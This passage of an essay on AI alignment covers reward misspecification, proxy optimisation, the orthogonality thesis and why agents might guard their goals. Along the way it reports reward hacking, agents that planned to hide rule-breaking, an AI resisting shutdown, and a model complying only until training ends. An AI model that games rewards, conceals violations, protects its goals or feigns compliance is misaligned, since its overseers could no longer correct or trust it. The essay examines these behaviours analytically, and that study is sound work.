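There is some experimental evidence of this problem. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, which suggests that people had approved of progress towards the key. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If it earns reward each time a patient resists the urge for a minute, and none after the patient recovers, it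 earns the most by never moving the patient on to longer periods.

Designers who know which states are only means to a goal can safely reward progress toward it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the robot gains reward when it picks up the key and loses the same amount when it puts the key down or finishes using it, so waiting earns nothing. This does not help if the designers learned the reward from data and cannot easily separate the means from the goal.

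### Whether optimising a proxy must do harm

These cases fit a common account of how AI goes wrong, in which designers cannot write down what they value and a system does damage by maximising a simpler *proxy*. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave this account a mathematical form in 2020. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the danger is real but arises under different conditions from the ones they gave.

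Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of features. True utility depends on all of them, but the stated objective, or proxy, depends on only some and increases with each of those. Resources are limited, so having more of one feature eventually means having less of another, and each feature has a lowest possible level. They prove that maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest level. If one of those features were any higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

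This does not yet show that anyone is worse off. Suppose the robot's work has two features, speed $x$ and care $y$, and the robot can manage any non-negative combination with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True utility is $x + y$, but the proxy counts only speed. A robot that maximises the proxy ends with no care at all, so its speed and true utility are both about 4.25. That is worse than if it began with 3 of each, for a true utility of 6, but better than if it began with 2 of each, for a true utility of 4. The best possible true utility is about 6.64.

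Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm, which they call compactness, holds in this example for any starting point. Neth objects that the condition shows only that the proxy would do harm if the neglected features could fall far enough, which may not be possible. The condition also excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, though a proxy can do damage even with such a limit.

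Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal balance* requires that in the best achievable states, at least one neglected feature is above its lowest level. If so, maximising the proxy never gives the best result. *Actual balance* requires that some neglected feature is above its lowest level now, and that every achievable state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were. The robot that starts with 3 of each feature satisfies actual balance, but the one that starts with 2 does not.

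Neth's version is more convincing because it makes the harm depend on what people already have. A robot that optimises only for speed may help someone with no delivery service but harm someone who already has a good one. But the results describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon things start to get worse. They also assume that something maximises the proxy. Turner argues that training on reward need not produce a system that wants reward, which is a reason to doubt that a trained system maximises the proxy, though training still pushes behaviour towards a higher proxy score.

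If people can tell when true utility starts to fall, they can stop and choose a better proxy. Neth thinks this is sensible but difficult, because the damage may be delayed or have several causes, and because an AI system may not let people switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy continually to include whichever features matter most and least at the time. Neth replies that anyone who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy.

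### What each remedy can repair

Designers can collect richer feedback, make the system uncertain about its objective, or check which concepts it has. These remedies address different parts of the gap between the stated objective and what the designers meant.

| What goes wrong | Richer feedback | Uncertainty about the objective | Checking internal concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents approve of a sealed box with a broken vase in it | Helps if some of them open the box before judging | Helps if the robot allows for their not having seen the vase | Can show whether the robot represents the vase at all |
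| The reward model overrates recycling bins | Helps if people judge enough deliveries to bins | Can lead the robot to ask before it uses one | Helps little, since the robot may understand bins well |
| The reward includes holding the key | Helps if people also judge holding it when there is nothing to deliver | Helps if the robot considers that the key may be only a means | Helps little, since the robot may understand keys well |
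| A resident wants parcels left with a caretaker who does not exist | Helps if someone asks her what she wants instead | Can lead the robot to ask her | Can show that nothing in the robot's model matches |

More feedback is of limited use if people misjudge what they see. In one early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit such feedback to what the person believed had happened. They describe behaviour by the strength of various features. If $\lambda$ lists the features that are really present, $b$ lists those the person believes are present, and $R$ lists how much she values each, then

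$$\text{true worth} = \lambda \cdot R, \qquad \text{her score} = b \cdot R.$$

A machine that knows $b$ can work backwards from her scores to $R$, provided that her beliefs about different examples vary enough.

In one of their examples, a person scores pieces of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If she never notices a flaw in anything she scores, her feedback doesn't show what she thinks of flaws, and a reward that favours them fits it as well as the correct one. Suppose she also scores a piece that seems to her just like the first except that it has a flaw. The difference between the two scores shows how much she dislikes flaws. The machine can then infer that she would have marked down the first piece too if she had noticed its flaw, even though she still thinks it is sound. So people do not have to judge everything correctly, but they must notice each thing that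 matters at least some of the time, and the machine must know what they believed.

Uncertainty works best for gaps the machine can represent. In an assistance game, the robot could consider both that residents like recycling bins and that the scores for bins are a mistake, which would give it a reason to ask. But if its model contains only tags and positions, it can form hypotheses only about those, and it will not ask who owns the parcel.

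Checking the machine's concepts addresses that gap. Lang and Forré show that designers who don't know a person's own features exactly can use a machine's features instead, provided that a fixed weighted combination of the machine's features reproduces each of hers, both for what really happens and for what she believes. If her feedback, interpreted using the machine's features, then leaves no ambiguity about how good behaviour is, the designers can recover what she values. Lang and Forré see a resemblance to sparse autoencoders and suggest using existing AI models to build such a translation between the machine's features and hers, but they have not tested this. Probes can also find a concept inside a system, though the system may not use it. Even if engineers found a variable in the robot's model that matched "the parcel is with its owner" in every case, they would still have to get the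 robot to act to bring that about.

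## Whether understanding the intended goal leads a system to adopt it

Suppose training has given the delivery robot the goal of putting parcels on doormats. Its designers then send it a memo explaining that they never cared about doormats and wanted parcels to reach the people who ordered them. The robot understands the memo perfectly and can predict how its designers would judge any delivery. It may now adopt their goal, or it may keep trying to put parcels on doormats.

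On the view that a goal can move an agent only if the agent knows of it, the robot could not have aimed at getting parcels to their owners before it had some idea of that goal. But this view doesn't imply that having the idea is enough to make the robot act on it. A chess player works out her opponent's plan in detail so that she can stop it. Similarly, the memo gives the robot a belief about its designers' goal, but the robot need not adopt that goal.

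### Knowing without caring

People sometimes argue that a very intelligent machine would be safe because it would know what we meant by our instructions. They say that a machine that put everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs when told to make us happy would have misunderstood something obvious, and that a machine that confused could hardly be dangerous.

The usual reply is that a machine could understand what its designers meant without adopting it as a goal. They gave it a goal before it understood them, and understanding them later need not change that goal. Similarly, people who learn that evolution favoured genetic fitness do not usually start to pursue it. Telling the machine to do what its designers meant helps only if it already aims to do that, because otherwise the instruction only gives it more information about them.

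The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some evidence for this reply, since they knew the rules of their exercise and planned to hide that they had broken them. But they may have cared somewhat about the rules and more about passing.

An agent can also change its behaviour completely without changing what it values. Suppose the robot had wanted to do whatever its designers want, and had believed that they wanted parcels on doormats. After reading the memo, it would look for owners, but its goal would be the same. Marks and colleagues' model may have behaved this way when it exploited errors in reward models that it had only read about. So for each argument that understanding changes an agent's goal, we should ask whether understanding changes what the agent values or only what it thinks its old goal requires.

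### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reply rests on a general claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal.

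Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and any goal has to be connected to how the system makes decisions. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

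Armstrong defends the remaining claim by arguing that anyone who denies it must believe there is some goal that no efficient system could pursue. They must believe that even a society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years to work on it could not design an efficient system with that goal. This is hard to believe about a goal like making paperclips.

The argument shows that such systems are possible, but not that we are likely to build one. Armstrong regards the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people confuse this modest claim with the claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

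The thesis fits David Hume's view that a belief, even about what is good, cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, the robot's understanding of the memo could never be enough to send it to the owners. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming them.

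Bostrom also separates intelligence from a richer idea of rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. His thesis therefore leaves open whether every possible goal is compatible with full rationality. He claims only that a powerful planner might not be rational in this richer sense.

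### Why an agent might protect its goal

Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have them later. Suppose the robot has 100 parcels to deliver. It will leave all 100 on doormats if it keeps its current goal, but only 30 if it adopts its designers' goal and hands most of them to people. While it is deciding, it still wants parcels on doormats, so it will prefer to keep its current goal. Understanding the designers' goal better would not change this decision, because the robot does not use that goal to judge the options.

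Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may choose to change its goal anyway:

1. Other agents can see what it wants and will cooperate with it only if it wants something else, such as to keep its promises.
2. Others care what its goals are, and it has a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
3. It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
4. Part of its goal costs more to store than it is worth, because it will hardly ever make a difference.

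If the designers threaten to scrap the robot unless it adopts their goal, for example, it can expect 30 parcels on doormats if it agrees and none if it refuses. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a more extravagant bargain. A powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures one that wants paperclips. It offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the captive adopts its goal. If the captive refuses, it will destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds. The captive accepts. In these cases the agent does adopt a different goal, but only because doing so served its old one.

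Bostrom's argument assumes that an agent knows its goal and can predict the effects of changing it. He suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. Present language models may resemble people in this way, since Blandfort and Pawar found them poor at predicting their own behaviour. A system that knows so little about its own dispositions cannot easily protect them. This makes its goals easier to change, but no more likely to become the ones its designers intended.

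### Socrates and Aristotle on acting against knowledge

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows, or even believes, that he could be doing something better will carry on with what he is doing. He rejects what most people believe, which is that someone can know what is best and do something else because pleasure or fear overcomes him (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Weakness of Will*).

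Socrates starts from the popular view that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. Suppose a man eats too much cake although he knows that the stomach ache will outweigh the enjoyment. People say that he does something bad because pleasure overcomes him. If pleasure is the good, this means that he does something bad because the good overcomes him, even though the good in the cake doesn't make up for the bad. Socrates finds this ridiculous. He thinks the man has misjudged the amounts, because a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than a distant pain, much as nearby objects look bigger than distant ones. A skill of measuring pleasures and pains would correct the mistake, so Socrates concludes that giving in to temptation is a kind of ignorance.

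Even if this is right, it does not help the designers much. The man already wanted a pleasant life, and the skill of measuring would only show him what such a life requires. Similarly, better knowledge would help a robot that wants parcels on doormats put more of them there. To make the robot care about the owners, the designers would need it to see the owners' good as part of what it already wants.

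Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates's view conflicts with what plainly happens. He thought that a weak-willed person has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. The person may know that he should avoid sweet things and still not apply this to the sweet in front of him, because he has an appetite for it. Aristotle compared such people to drunks who recite a philosopher's verses without understanding them. He therefore partly agreed with Socrates, since he held that appetite does not overcome knowledge in the fullest sense.

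If Aristotle is right, even people who accept a goal can fail to act on what they know about it. These weak-willed people act against their own choice and regret it. A robot that reads the memo and keeps looking for doormats is more like the person Aristotle called intemperate, who pursues pleasure by choice and has no regrets. The robot is pursuing the goal it has, so teaching it self-control would only make it better at finding doormats.

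### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could be intelligent enough to be dangerous and still never question its goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. In the first sense, intelligent machines are expected to escape our control because they surpass us in almost every kind of thinking, which should include thinking about which goals are worth having. The second sense is skill at achieving a given goal, and Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only in this sense.

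Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. According to warnings about AI, it might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People can step back from a game in this way, as when an adult lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy it.

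Häggström replies that the machine could consider this thought and reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "more important" is judged by the machine's own goal, it is also false that anything is more important than winning at Go. If it is judged by some other standard, such as the Ten Commandments, the machine may agree that it is breaking them and carry on.

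This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. Häggström doubts that such truths exist but admits he cannot rule them out. He also admits that part of his case is circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip-making machine could not come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would have had a different goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. But one could say the same of anyone who changes their mind about what matters. If every change counts as following an older goal, the claim that agents keep their final goals is true by definition and cannot help us predict what they will do.

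### Dung's assessment

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon. He argues that the thesis treats intelligence as independent of a system's goals, but not of its ability to reason about morality. A machine could write the best papers in ethics and still have making paperclips as its only goal. It could probably reconsider that goal, but it would usually have no motive to change it.

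However, people do change their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations. People may differ from machines, or their final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. The second explanation makes final goals look more stable by excluding the ones people revise. A person on hunger strike still feels hungry, so her drive has not changed, but we can infer little from that drive about what she lives for.

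Dung also considers *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motive to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of philosophers specialising in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards this view. If it is true, a superintelligent machine that knows what is right would seem to have a motive to do it. Dung does not find this comforting, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists already say that people who talk well about morality but feel no pull towards it are not making real moral judgements. They would say the same about a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

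Dung thinks that opponents of the orthogonality thesis would need to show that a system cannot learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Peter Railton's work, which Dung discusses, comes closest to showing this. Railton suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a system that became generally intelligent might normally become responsive to moral features too. Dung replies that understanding morality does not motivate a system to act morally. This reply works only if "responding" to moral features means understanding them, because a system that acts differently in response to them already has some moral motivation.

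Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to be good at earning almost any reward. He says it is still an open question whether they could use equally varied rewards to train a system that does a wide range of complex tasks. He also assumes that the reward is the system's final goal. The CoinRun agent shows that this assumption is unsafe, but because it skilfully runs past the coin, it is still a good example of skill without the intended goal.

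### Totschnig's argument

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Totschnig argues that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world in two ways. The first concerns what the goal means. He uses an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers turning all the world's paper, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips. The machine must then decide whether an object that nobody could ever use to clip paper is still a paperclip. If it decides that the object is not, it has a reason to stop. Totschnig thinks that precise technical definitions would not prevent such questions, because the definitions rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong.

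In this example, the machine learns what its old goal requires and does not acquire a new one. Totschnig recognises that his opponents can say this, but replies that people who cannot predict how a machine will interpret its goal have little control over the machine, even if the goal's wording never changes. This is a fair warning to designers, and it applies just as much when they have given the machine a good goal.

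Totschnig's second argument, which he thinks is decisive, is that an agent's understanding also affects whether it considers a goal valid. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and would therefore drop any goal it could not justify. If he is right, understanding would change what the machine pursues as well as how it pursues it.

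An agent can have a goal without thinking that anything justifies it. Williams's drinker may want gin even if he sees no deeper value in it. A machine would drop an unjustified goal only if it already cared about having justified ones, and Bostrom allows for such goals about goals. Designers might be able to give a machine this concern, or a machine might pick it up from training on human writing, but Totschnig has not shown that intelligence alone would produce it.

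A system that changed its goal would not necessarily adopt the one its designers intended. Müller and Cannon's argument concerns what is right, and the designers may want something trivial or wrong. Totschnig concludes that we should stop fearing a machine that endlessly makes paperclips and stop hoping for a superhuman machine that stays under our control.

### Why timing matters

These arguments mostly concern an agent that already has a goal and then learns about another. A system can also learn what its designers want while training is still forming its goals. Training can then change the system without its agreement, and a system that knows nothing about training cannot resist the change.

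| When the robot comes to understand its designers' goal | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Before it has any settled goal | Training may build its goal from this idea, or from the idea of a doormat if both usually lead to reward |
| When it already wants doormats but does not know that training could change this | Further training can still change its goal, if it includes houses where the two goals lead to different rewards |
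| When it already wants doormats and knows how training works | If it cares about future deliveries, it has a reason to do what its designers want until training ends |
| After training has ended | It keeps its goal, unless that goal itself recommends a change |

Aristotle similarly held that people acquire good character through habits formed in youth, and that argument has little effect on someone who lacks those habits.

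How much an agent's initial goal matters depends on how its goal changes later. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures the goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If a strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent discovers and obeys the same morality, the goal will always settle in the same place. There may also be several places it could settle, each reached from a different range of initial goals. Designers would then need to give the system an initial goal within the right range, but it would not have to be exactly right.

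Language models learn a lot about what people want before they receive any reward, so later training can draw on an idea of the intended goal that they already have. But they also learn early about training and about machines that deceive their makers. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a system that understands its training objective early may pursue it only while it expects training to continue.

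Jose and Stastny's experiments suggest that what a model has already read can affect what it learns from reward, but not always in the way its trainers hope. Their models understood the idea that cheating was acceptable and could defend it, but they still behaved badly in other ways once they had learned to cheat.
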